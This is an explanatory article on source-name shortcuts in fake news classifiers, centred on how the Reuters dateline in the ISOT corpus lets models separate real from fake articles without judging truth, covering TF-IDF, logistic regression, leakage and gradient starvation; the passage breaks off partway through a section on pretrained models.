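# Source-name shortcuts in text classifiers: how outlet names such as Reuters come to dominate feature importance

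## News datelines, text classifiers and the ISOT corpus

In fake news detection, a program usually classifies news articles as real or fake from their text. Many researchers train such programs on the ISOT Fake News Dataset, a collection of 44,898 English-language articles from a laboratory at the University of Victoria in Canada. One of its real articles, headlined "Trump signs tax, government spending bills into law", begins "WASHINGTON (Reuters) - U.S. President Donald Trump". Every real article comes from Reuters, and nearly all of them contain that name in brackets, while almost none of the fake ones do. A program can therefore separate the classes by looking for a single word, whether or not the articles are true. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule like this, which works on the benchmark but fails when the data change.

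The words before the dash are a dateline, which opens a news story with the place it comes from, often with the date and, in agency stories, the agency's name. Reuters is a news agency whose journalists write stories for newspapers, broadcasters and websites to publish, so it puts its name in the text itself. A byline names the writer. One ISOT story, about a package of manure sent to the US Treasury secretary, has both side by side: "By Bernie Woodall (Reuters) -".

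The source name is the name of the outlet or agency that published an article, wherever it appears in the text. Its most regular position is the dateline. Some datelines name two cities, as in "NEW YORK/WASHINGTON (Reuters) -", and some name none and start with the bracket. Reuters is also named outside datelines. For instance, a story on Mexican taxes cites a document "seen by Reuters", and a regular feature of Donald Trump's tweets opens with a standing note that Reuters has not edited them.

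### From words to a prediction

To build a text classifier, a researcher takes labeled articles, turns each one into a list of numbers, and runs an algorithm that finds the weights connecting the numbers to the labels. The simplest numbers are word counts, which ignore word order. An article might be recorded as "said" six times, "senate" twice, and zero for every vocabulary word it lacks.

Raw counts give high weight to words such as "the", which are frequent everywhere. A common remedy is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which rises when an article repeats a word and falls when many articles share it. Ahmed (2017) gives an example in *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity*, the thesis that first used the ISOT articles. A 200-word document contains "people" five times, and the word occurs in 100 of the 500 documents in the collection.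 The term frequency is 5/200, or 0.025, and the inverse document frequency is 1 + log₁₀(500/100), about 1.70. Their product, the TF-IDF value, is about 0.042.

Several versions of the formula exist. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of the ISOT corpus, used this one:

tf′(t, d) = 1 + ln tf(t, d)

idf(t) = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times term t occurs in article d, N is the number of training articles, and df(t) is the number of training articles that contain t. The value of a term is tf′ × idf, or zero if the article lacks the term. The last step divides all of an article's values by the square root of the sum of their squares, which puts long and short articles on the same scale. Because of the logarithm in the first line, five occurrences count about 2.6 times as much as one. In Ahmed's example, "people" would get 2.61 × 2.60,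 or about 6.8, before the last step. A word in all 500 documents would have an idf of exactly 1, and a word in only one of them about 6.5.

Verma applied the formula to single words and to pairs of adjacent words, left out very common and very rare terms, and capped the vocabulary at 50,000. The average article has non-zero values for about 190 of these terms.

Logistic regression converts the values into a probability. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and maps the sum onto the range from 0 to 1:

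P(fake | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of one half, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 about 0.12. A term with a positive weight thus makes "fake" more probable, and a term with a negative weight makes "real" more probable. Training consists in finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)))

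where yᵢ is +1 for a fake training article and −1 for a real one. The sum on the right is large when the model is confident and wrong, and close to zero when it is confident and right. The term on the left penalises large weights, and a larger C makes that penalty matter less. Verma chose linear models of this kind because each term has exactly one weight, which a researcher can look up or delete. The sign of a weight depends on a convention, however. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), another study that uses ISOT, codes fake as 0 and real as 1, and under that coding a word typical of Reuters has a positive weight.

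A model may fit the articles it learned from and still fail on others, so researchers hold some back for testing. Verma split 38,826 articles at random, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing between models, and 20% (7,766 articles) for the final test. Ahmed used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats an 80/20 split five times so that each article is used for testing once. In both cases, the same publishers supply the training and test articles.

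### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a test set holds ten articles, four fake and six real, and the classifier ranks them by their probability of being fake.

| Rank | Probability of "fake" | True label | Share of fakes down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | fake | 1/1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | fake | 2/2 |
| 3 | 0.80 | real | |
| 4 | 0.70 | fake | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.60 | real | |
| 6 | 0.30 | fake | 4/6 |
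| 7 | 0.20 | real | |
| 8 | 0.15 | real | |
| 9 | 0.10 | real | |
| 10 | 0.05 | real | |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier labels the first five articles fake. It is right about three of them, wrong about two, and misses the fake article at rank 6.

- Accuracy is the share of all articles that get the correct label: 7/10, or 0.70.
- Precision is the share of articles with the label "fake" that really are fake: 3/5, or 0.60.
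- Recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier finds: 3/4, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R): here 0.67.

Verma treats "fake" as the positive class when calculating precision, recall and F1, because a false positive suppresses a legitimate article and a false negative lets misinformation through.

F1 also depends on the share of articles that are fake. A program that labels everything fake would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57 on these ten articles. If only one of the ten were fake, the same program would have an F1 of 0.18.

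Average precision needs no cutoff. It is the mean of the shares in the last column, (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67)/4, or 0.85. It reaches 1 when every fake article ranks above every real one. In a large test set, a random ordering gives a score roughly equal to the proportion of articles that are fake.

### Labels by article and by publisher

The direct way to label articles is to check each one. According to *FakeNewsNet*, a repository of fake news data, five BuzzFeed journalists fact-checked 1,627 articles claim by claim. The articles came from nine news outlets and covered seven days in September 2016. This took a lot of work and produced a corpus less than a twentieth the size of ISOT. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 datasets and called getting good labels for whether a text is true "challenging and time-consuming,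 even for experts". Short texts are easier to label. LIAR, a dataset that Verma also used, consists of brief political statements rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation.

Judging each publisher once and giving all its articles the same label takes less work than labelling articles one by one. The project page *Fact Checking* offers a corpus of this type, with satire, hoaxes and propaganda from seven publishers. Seven decisions determine the labels of about 60,000 articles, including 14,170 from The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

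A publisher label describes the publisher's general record. An unreliable site may well print an accurate story, and a reliable agency makes mistakes. The Woodall story in ISOT opens with a correction because an earlier version gave the wrong employer for one of the people in it. Both versions would count as real under publisher labels.

Errors of this sort may be rare enough to ignore. The problem is more serious when all of a publisher's articles fall into one class. Verma notes that this is the case in ISOT, where no publisher has both true and false articles. A classifier's score on ISOT therefore cannot show whether it responds to what the articles report or to who published them.

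### How the ISOT corpus came about

ISOT stands for Information Security and Object Technology, the name of the Victoria laboratory. Hadeer Ahmed collected the first version there for a master's thesis, supervised by Issa Traore, on fake reviews and fake news. Ahmed, Traore and Sherif Saad then published the work as *Detecting opinion spams and fake news using text classification* (2017).

According to the thesis, Ahmed first tried the method on political articles from different years and reached 98% accuracy, so decided to gather real and fake articles from the same year and even the same month. The real articles came from Reuters.com. The fake ones came from a Kaggle dataset, whose compiler had taken them from unreliable sites that PolitiFact was working with Facebook to eliminate. Ahmed kept 12,600 articles of each class, all political, from 2016 and longer than 200 characters. The experiments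 used 2,000 of them, on the US election and related topics, and the best accuracy was 92%. This design partly matches the two classes by period and topic, but it doesn't control for publisher, and could hardly do so with only one publisher on the real side.

The corpus now in circulation is larger, with 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles, mostly from 2016 and 2017. According to *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026), the fake articles come from sites that PolitiFact and Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. The ISOT research lab writes that the truthful articles come from "different legitimate news sites", which is hard to reconcile with Ahmed's account and with the articles themselves, nearly all of which name Reuters.

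Copies of the ISOT corpus go by several names. Verma worked from a Kaggle version called "Fake and Real News". *Dac-Fake* (2025) uses the same 44,898 articles under the name "Reuter dataset". *corpus_isot_fake_news*, a version for the statistical language R, omits articles of ten words or fewer and has 44,244. The corpus is probably also part of larger ones. *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* merges four collections, one of them called "Reuters", into 72,134 articles. Similar results on two of these datasets may therefore come from the same articles.

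Verma judges ISOT to be among the most frequently used public resources for fake news detection, and recent papers support this. ISOT is one of seven datasets in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026), and *When Benchmarks Mislead* samples 20,000 articles from it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests media literacy in language models, uses 413 pairs of ISOT articles, each with one trustworthy and one less trustworthy text on the same topic. Classifiers trained on the corpus routinely score above 0.98 in accuracy and F1.

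### What the two classes contain

Verma computed the composition of the corpus from the raw files. The two classes differ in several ways unrelated to truth. The fake class has 6,026 duplicate article bodies, compared with 225 in the real class, and 835 articles with bodies shorter than 50 characters, compared with one. Fake articles are still longer on average, at 437 words to 396, and 2,926 of them fall outside the real articles' date range. After cleaning the text and removing duplicates, Verma had 38,826 articles, 46% of them fake.

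In the ISOT corpus, the source name separates real articles from fake ones almost completely. "(Reuters)" occurs in 99.21% of the real articles (roughly 21,250) and 0.04% of the fake ones (about ten).

Each article also comes with a title, a date and a "subject", a topic label that is separate from the text. The subjects divide the classes completely:

| Class | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
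| Real | politicsNews | 11,272 |
| Real | worldnews | 10,145 |
| Fake | News | 9,050 |
| Fake | politics | 6,841 |
| Fake | left-news | 4,459 |
| Fake | Government News | 1,570 |
| Fake | US_News | 783 |
| Fake | Middle-east | 778 |

No subject occurs in both classes, partly because politics articles are listed under "politicsNews" in one and "politics" in the other. A classifier that receives the subject along with the text can therefore determine the label from the subject alone.

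## What makes a cue a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that succeed on a benchmark but fail under harder conditions. Their example is a neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and moons are smaller. A program could go by shape, the number of white pixels or position, and any of these rules would also pass a test on new pictures of the same kind. The network learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the objects.

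Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut can keep working on new examples from the same source. A random split therefore exposes overfitting but doesn't expose a shortcut based on the publisher in ISOT, because both parts have the same publishers. By Verma's counts, the rule "real if the text contains '(Reuters)'" classifies about 99.6% of the corpus correctly, but it would label a true report from a local newspaper as fake.

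Geirhos and colleagues name the Clever Hans effect as one forerunner of the idea. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from its questioner. Their example of a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans is a closer parallel to the outlet's name. The program did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on those from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the rate of pneumonia there.

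### Related terms

A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation in its data. Researchers use "spurious correlation" in three senses, according to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022): a correlation with no apparent reason behind it, one that does not hold in new contexts, or any correlation between a single word and a label. The correlation between "Reuters" and "real" is spurious in the last two senses. The first is harder to apply, since there is an obvious reason to expect accurate stories from a news agency.

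A confounder is a factor that influences two things and so makes them vary together. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to factors that are informative about both the text and the label in the training data. In ISOT, the confounder is the publisher. An article from Reuters contains the agency's name because Reuters published it, and it has the label "real" for the same reason. The name has no influence on the label, because deleting it from every article would leave all the labels the same.

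An annotation artefact is a correlation that comes from the people who write or label the examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky cite a case from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In SNLI, the words "cat" and "sleeping" are correlated with the contradiction label, although neither has anything to do with contradiction. Nobody labelled the ISOT articles one by one, so the agency's name is an artefact of how Ahmed collected them, not of annotation.

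Leakage is the broadest of these terms. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. In Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, it covers any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from the way researchers collect, sample or preprocess their data. They found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers, and distinguished eight types. Three of the types fit ISOT:

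- Duplicates. The same article can land in both the training and the test set.
- Illegitimate features. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. ISOT's "subject" labels are a feature of this sort.
- Sampling bias. The test data do not represent the cases that the researchers make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan include here what is evidently the same pneumonia study that Geirhos and colleagues treat as a shortcut.

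The terms overlap, but they pick out different cues in ISOT.

| Cue | Where it is | Leakage? | Shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subject" label | In a separate column | Yes | No, because articles from elsewhere have no such label |
| "(Reuters)" in the dateline | In the text | Yes | Yes |
| House style | Throughout the text | Only in Kapoor and Narayanan's broad sense | Yes |

A researcher can drop the source column and delete the outlet's name from the text. House style is harder to remove because it isn't confined to a column or a single word. It includes, for instance, how an agency attributes statements with "said" and how a website credits its pictures.

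An experiment with planted cues indicates that a classifier can use style alone as a shortcut. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) altered Yelp customer reviews, which are rated from one to five stars. In one version, they added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. In another, a language model rewrote the reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and the share written like Shakespeare rose with the star rating in the same way. They trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, on each version, then tested it on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. Reversing the pattern lowered accuracy from 63% to 36% for the planted word and from 60% to 33% for the planted styles. However, Shakespeare and Hemingway are much easier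 to tell apart than two news outlets.

### Provenance signature and content

Verma gives a formal version of the problem. An article d is a pair (s, c). The provenance signature s consists of everything in the text that depends on the publisher, such as wording, formatting and the outlet's name. The content c is what bears on whether the article is true. A classifier f should make as few errors as possible on the articles it will meet in use:

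R_use(f) = the expected share of articles with f(d) ≠ y, for articles drawn from real use

A benchmark estimates the same quantity for articles drawn from the benchmark. The two agree only if both kinds of article are alike, and in ISOT they differ in the following way:

I(s; y) in the benchmark ≫ I(s; y) in use

Here I(s; y) is the mutual information between the signature and the label. It measures how much the uncertainty about the label falls when the signature is known:

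I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s), where H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The uncertainty H(y) is 1 bit for two equally common labels, and 0.998 bits in ISOT, where 48% of the articles are real. Verma's percentages for "(Reuters)" imply that knowing whether an article contains the tag reduces this uncertainty to about 0.035 bits. The tag alone therefore gives about 0.96 bits of information about the label, and the full signature gives at least as much.

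For comparison, imagine a service that checks equal numbers of true and false articles from many outlets. Suppose "(Reuters)" occurs in 5% of the true articles and 1% of the false ones. An article with the tag would be five times as likely to be true as false, but only 3% of articles would have it, and the mutual information would be about 0.01 bits. A classifier that relied on the tag alone would do barely better than guessing on the other 97%.

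Minimising errors on the benchmark does not favour c over s, so a learning algorithm will use s if it is easier to extract. Verma concludes that only different data or a different way of testing can remove the bias, and that a larger model or more data of the same kind will not.

The formula separates s from c, but in practice some words are hard to assign to one or the other. When a Reuters story cites a document "seen by Reuters", the name is part of the signature, but readers also learn from the phrase that journalists have examined the document. Attribution with "said" is a habit of agency prose, but it also helps make a report checkable.

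### Should any single word predict a label?

The definitions so far assume that some correlations between words and labels are legitimate. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) rejects this assumption for tasks that require an understanding of language. It defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label on its own. With two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. The paper's main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It is more common in favourable reviews, but it can also occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would not judge a review by this word alone. The paper attributes the correlation to how often reviewers use the word, not to how sentences get their meaning.

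They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose that half of all sentences containing a word are positive, and that the person collecting the data discards each negative one with probability r. The share of positive sentences among those with the word is then

p(positive | word) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, two thirds of the sentences with the word are positive, and if r is 1, all of them are. Collecting more sentences in the same way does not change this share. It only makes the deviation easier to detect, for which Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

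z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of occurrences of the word, p̂ is the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. For SNLI, which has three labels, p₀ is 1/3. After a correction for testing 28,000 words at once, a word counts as an artefact if z exceeds about 5. Very many words do, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there". These words also affect models. When Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, its probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z than for words with low z.

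By the same formula, "(Reuters)" in ISOT has a z of about 150. But the test cannot distinguish the agency's name from "amazing", which would also fail the test in any large collection of film reviews.

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that two words can both correlate with a label even though only one of them affects it. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both associated with positive reviews in a dataset. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the label.

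To find out when words are uninformative, Eisenstein constructs sentences with three parts: a food, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. The food and the sentiment occur together with these probabilities:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The share of positive sentences among those about pizza is (1 + α)/2. If α is 0.6, the share is 80%, although the food has no effect on the sentiment. Setting α to 0 removes the correlation.

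The other two parts are harder to balance. Suppose one in ten positive sentences and one in ten negative sentences contain a negation. Then "isn't" is uninformative, but "delicious" is far more common in positive sentences. To balance "delicious", most negative sentences would have to take the form "isn't delicious", and then "isn't" would predict a negative label. Both parts are uninformative only if exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negation. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real text will be somewhat informative, even if the data is collected without bias. The correlations worth removing are those where a word is informative but changing the word would not change the label.

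The outlet's name meets both conditions if the label is supposed to mean "true". An editor could replace "(Reuters)" with the name of another agency without changing whether the events in the article happened. But this is a judgement about how news works, and word counts can't establish it. Eisenstein's central claim is that every useful definition of spuriousness depends on such domain knowledge.

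Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, refine the distinction with two probabilities:

PN = p(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

PS = p(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

Y(·) is the label an example would have after the change in brackets. The probability of necessity, PN, is the chance that replacing the feature makes an example lose its label. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that adding the feature to an example without the label makes it acquire that label. Joshi and colleagues average both over contexts and define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS.

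By this definition the director's name "Spielberg" is spurious in film reviews, and so is "not" in natural language inference, since neither is enough to determine the label. They differ in whether they are necessary. Replacing "Spielberg" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while removing "not" often turns a contradiction into something else. A good model should therefore ignore the director's name but has to use "not" together with the words around it. "(Reuters)" resembles "Spielberg" because adding it to a hoax or deleting it from an accurate report does not change whether the text is true.

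Schwartz and Stanovsky object to Gardner and colleagues' standard on other grounds. Suppose a training set has four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs and then get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Balancing word pairs as well would move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that many of these correlations are worth keeping. People need default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and drop them when the context contradicts them.

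Much of this disagreement comes from different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation with "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to it in a test of whether a machine understands language. Under all of the theories, a rule based on the agency's name in ISOT is faulty if the label should mean "true". The theories differ on a word such as "said". Gardner and colleagues would want it balanced across the labels, whereas Eisenstein would ask whether removing it changes what the article claims.

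### Similar cues in other corpora

The 20 Newsgroups corpus contains about 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, and the task is to identify which group each post came from. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, includes a warning about the corpus. In its page *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a simple classifier has to distinguish four groups, on atheism, religion, computer graphics and space, and is scored by its average F1 across them.

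| Training posts | Test posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Without headers, signatures and quotations | 0.773 |
| Without headers, signatures and quotations | Without headers, signatures and quotations | 0.770 |

The classifier had learned to rely on header lines, university affiliations, and the names and e-mail addresses of people who were posting at the time. Its score fell 11 points without them, and training on the stripped posts did not recover any of the loss, so the remaining text seems to support a score of about 0.77 for this classifier. Headers are part of a post, and a program that sorts newsgroup messages would have access to them. But the people who post change over time, and a rule based on their names stops working when they leave.

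In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found the same problem using LIME, their method for showing which words contributed to a prediction. They trained a classifier to separate the atheism posts from posts on Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead. "Posting" is almost as reliable a sign of its class as "(Reuters)" is in ISOT, but it occurs in far fewer texts, so the classifier must have used many other cues to reach 94%.

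In natural language inference, researchers look for such cues with a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. The correct label depends on both, yet Verma reports that such classifiers do substantially better than chance. One reason is that crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses and, as Joshi and colleagues note, tended to negate the premise when they needed a contradiction. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, negation is not associated with contradiction in this way in text produced under more natural conditions.

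The apparent size of a shortcut can also depend heavily on the test. Inference models tend to predict that a hypothesis follows from a premise if the two share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on the inference dataset MNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap where the hypothesis does not follow. It classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a dataset designed to expose this shortcut. The HANS pairs also contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the shortcut.

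Some film reviews contain a different kind of cue, a numeric rating such as "8/10". If a dataset takes its labels from the reviewers' own scores, the rating is close to sufficient for the label, so it is hardly spurious by Joshi and colleagues' definition. It is still leakage if the classifier is meant for reviews without scores. A film's name, by contrast, can be informative without being necessary or sufficient for the label. Joshi and colleagues suggest that "Titanic" might go with positive labels because search engines return favourable reviews of famous films.

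AG News, a corpus of short news items in four topic classes, contains the same agency tags as ISOT, plus others. In a sample of 94 items on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, 17 carry the tag of Reuters, the Associated Press (AP) or Agence France-Presse (AFP).

| Tag | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reuters) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (AP) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
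| (AFP) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing the most common topic for each tag would be right for 11 of the 17 items. That figure is inflated because the guesses are scored on the same items they come from, and 17 items are too few to show how well the tags predict the topic in the whole corpus. The AFP items suggest that a tag can sometimes override the subject matter. One of the four is about Chinese inflation and another is about the sale of a steel company, but both are labelled "World" rather than "Business". The Reuters items are spread over three topics, so the agency's name cannot separate the classes here as it does in ISOT.

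## How training gives the outlet's name its weight

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, gets its weights by counting. Its simplest form records only whether an article contains each word, compares how common the word is in the two classes, and adds up the logarithms of the ratios:

ln [P(real | x) / P(fake | x)] = ln(n_real / n_fake) + Σₜ ln [p(xₜ | real) / p(xₜ | fake)]

Here n_real and n_fake are the numbers of articles in each class, and p(xₜ | real) is the share of real articles that match the article being classified in having or lacking word t. With Verma's percentages, "(Reuters)" adds ln(0.9921/0.0004), about 7.82, for an article that contains it, and ln(0.0079/0.9996), about −4.84, for one that doesn't. The class sizes add −0.09. If an article contains "(Reuters)" and no other informative words, the odds that it is real are about 2,260 to 1.

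An ordinary word has far less influence. One that occurs in 60% of the fake articles and 30% of the real ones shifts the sum by ln 2, or 0.69, so it would take twelve such words to outweigh the name. Because naive Bayes treats words as independent within each class, the name's weight stays at 7.82 whatever other words are in the vocabulary.

### The first step of logistic regression

Logistic regression has to find its weights by repeated correction. A common method is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that all word weights start at zero and that the constant b gives every article the same probability of being fake, π = 0.523, which is the share of fake articles in ISOT. If y is 1 for fake and 0 for real, the average slope of the loss for word t is

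∂L/∂wₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢₜ

Pᵢ − yᵢ is the model's error on article i, and xᵢₜ is 1 if the article contains the word and 0 if not. Each real article with the word contributes π to the sum, and each fake one contributes −(1 − π). Adding these up gives π(1 − π)(p_real − p_fake), where p_real and p_fake are the shares of real and fake articles with the word. The first step, with step size η, goes the opposite way:

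Δwₜ = η π(1 − π)(p_fake − p_real)

The factor π(1 − π) is about 0.249 for every word, so the weight changes most for the word whose frequency differs most between the classes. The table compares the outlet's name with two invented words, using a step size of 1.

| Word | In real articles | In fake articles | Naive Bayes log-ratio | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(Reuters)" | 99.21% | 0.04% | 7.8 | −0.247 |
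| Common agency word | 60% | 30% | 0.7 | −0.075 |
| Rare agency word | 2% | 0% | 6.2 | −0.005 |

The log-ratio for the rare word is calculated after adding one to each count, to avoid dividing by zero. Naive Bayes gives the rare word nearly as much weight as the name because its weights depend on the ratio of the frequencies. In logistic regression, the first step depends on the difference between the frequencies, so the rare word's step is only a fiftieth of the name's.

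The loss has a single minimum, so the final weight doesn't depend on the first step. With the name as the only input and no penalty on large weights, the minimum is at a weight of −12.66, the distance between the two naive Bayes values, and a constant of 4.9. A penalty would hardly change this. With C = 1, a weight of that size adds ½ × 12.66², or about 80, to the penalty but lowers the summed loss from about 31,100 to 1,100.

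### Why TF-IDF does not stop it

TF-IDF gives less weight to words that appear in many articles. "Reuters" appears in 47% of ISOT articles, so its inverse document frequency is ln(1/0.47) + 1, or about 1.75. A word that appears in only five articles, the minimum for Verma's vocabulary, has an inverse document frequency of about 9.9.

The first step now depends on the difference between the word's average values in the two classes. If the name occurs once in each article that has it, its value averages 1.74 across the real articles before scaling for length. The rare word averages only about 0.002 despite its high factor, even if all five articles that contain it are real, because its value is zero in the other 21,412 real articles.

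Scaling for length is a greater obstacle. Suppose an article has 190 terms with a value of 5 each. Dividing by the length of the vector, about 69, leaves the name with a value of 0.025. To shift the sum by 12.66, the name's weight would have to be about 500, and the penalty would be about 124,000, four times the loss at the start. Training therefore stops at a smaller weight, and other words produce part of the shift, which affects the name's rank.

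### How the name holds back other words

Each article changes the weights in proportion to the model's error on it. At the start of training, the absolute errors on all ISOT articles add up to about 22,400. Once a model has fitted the name alone, without scaling or a penalty, they add up to about 355, so less than 2% of the original error is left to drive learning from anything else. Half of what remains comes from roughly 180 articles that are either real without the tag or fake with it.

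Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a network with one hidden layer under strong simplifying assumptions. Every example of one class has a first feature, a fraction λ of them also has a second, and the other class has neither. Both features are therefore perfect evidence. Training stops when the network reaches a confidence of 1 − δ on examples with only the first feature. At that point, its confidence in an example with only the second feature is at most

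1 / (1 + e^(−λ ln((1−δ)/δ)))

If the confidence is 99.99% and the second feature appears in a tenth of the class, the limit is 72%. If the feature appears in a hundredth of the class, the limit is 52%, hardly better than a guess. The agency's name would similarly limit a phrase that appeared in 10% of Reuters stories and in no fake article.

They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A standard network then classified all the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. It had learned nothing useful about the animals, even though their shapes were still visible.

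*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the theory to features of unequal strength and shows in a small example that the effect can set in abruptly. When a slight shift of the training points made one feature sufficient to separate two classes, the network did not use the other feature. Longer training, weight penalties and a different optimiser didn't change this. The paper also notes that not using weaker features can prevent overfitting if the test data have the same dominant feature, as they do in a random split of ISOT.

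### A rule about outlets or a rule about truth

So far the name has won because it predicts the label so well. One might hope that a better learner would find a rule about truth instead. Verma argues that it couldn't, because the data do not identify which rule is right:

1. No outlet in the corpus has both true and false articles.
2. The training loss depends only on the model's predictions.
3. The loss therefore cannot tell a rule about outlets from a rule about truth.
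4. The learner takes the rule that is easier to extract.

The labels were assigned by outlet, so a rule based on the outlet fits them by design. The 180 or so exceptions to the tag contradict a rule based on the tag alone, but not one based on the outlet, because a Reuters story without the tag still has the agency's style. Any accurate articles from the unreliable sites would contradict a rule based on truth, because they are still labeled "fake".

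Apart from the penalty on the weights, the loss depends only on the classifier's predictions. Two classifiers that assign the same probabilities to every training article have the same loss before the penalty is added, however they compute them. The penalty favours terms that improve many predictions at once, so it gives no advantage to a rule based on whether an article is true.

Nobody has a rule that can determine from an article's text alone whether it is true, because accuracy usually depends on evidence outside the article. Any rule about content that a classifier could realistically learn would make more errors on ISOT than a rule about outlets, so minimising the loss would favour the rule about outlets.

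Neural networks tend to prefer features that are easy to extract, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it (its availability). They built datasets with two features, a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed less often. When they made the shortcut 64 times as strong in the input, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it worse.

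*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) likewise found that networks favour the feature that is easiest to read from the model before training, sometimes over a more predictive one. A network trained on ISOT could come to rely on the outlet's name without this bias, because the name is both easy to extract and almost perfectly predictive. The bias matters more in a corpus where the text contains better evidence of truth, because a network could still favour the name.

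### Could a pretrained model prefer content?

A pretrained language model has learned from a large body of text before fine-tuning, which trains it further on a particular task. It might therefore treat some features as more important than a single word. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found some support for this objection in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on artificial sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. For instance, every positive sentence contained "the" and had a main verb ending in "-ing". They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules gave different labels.

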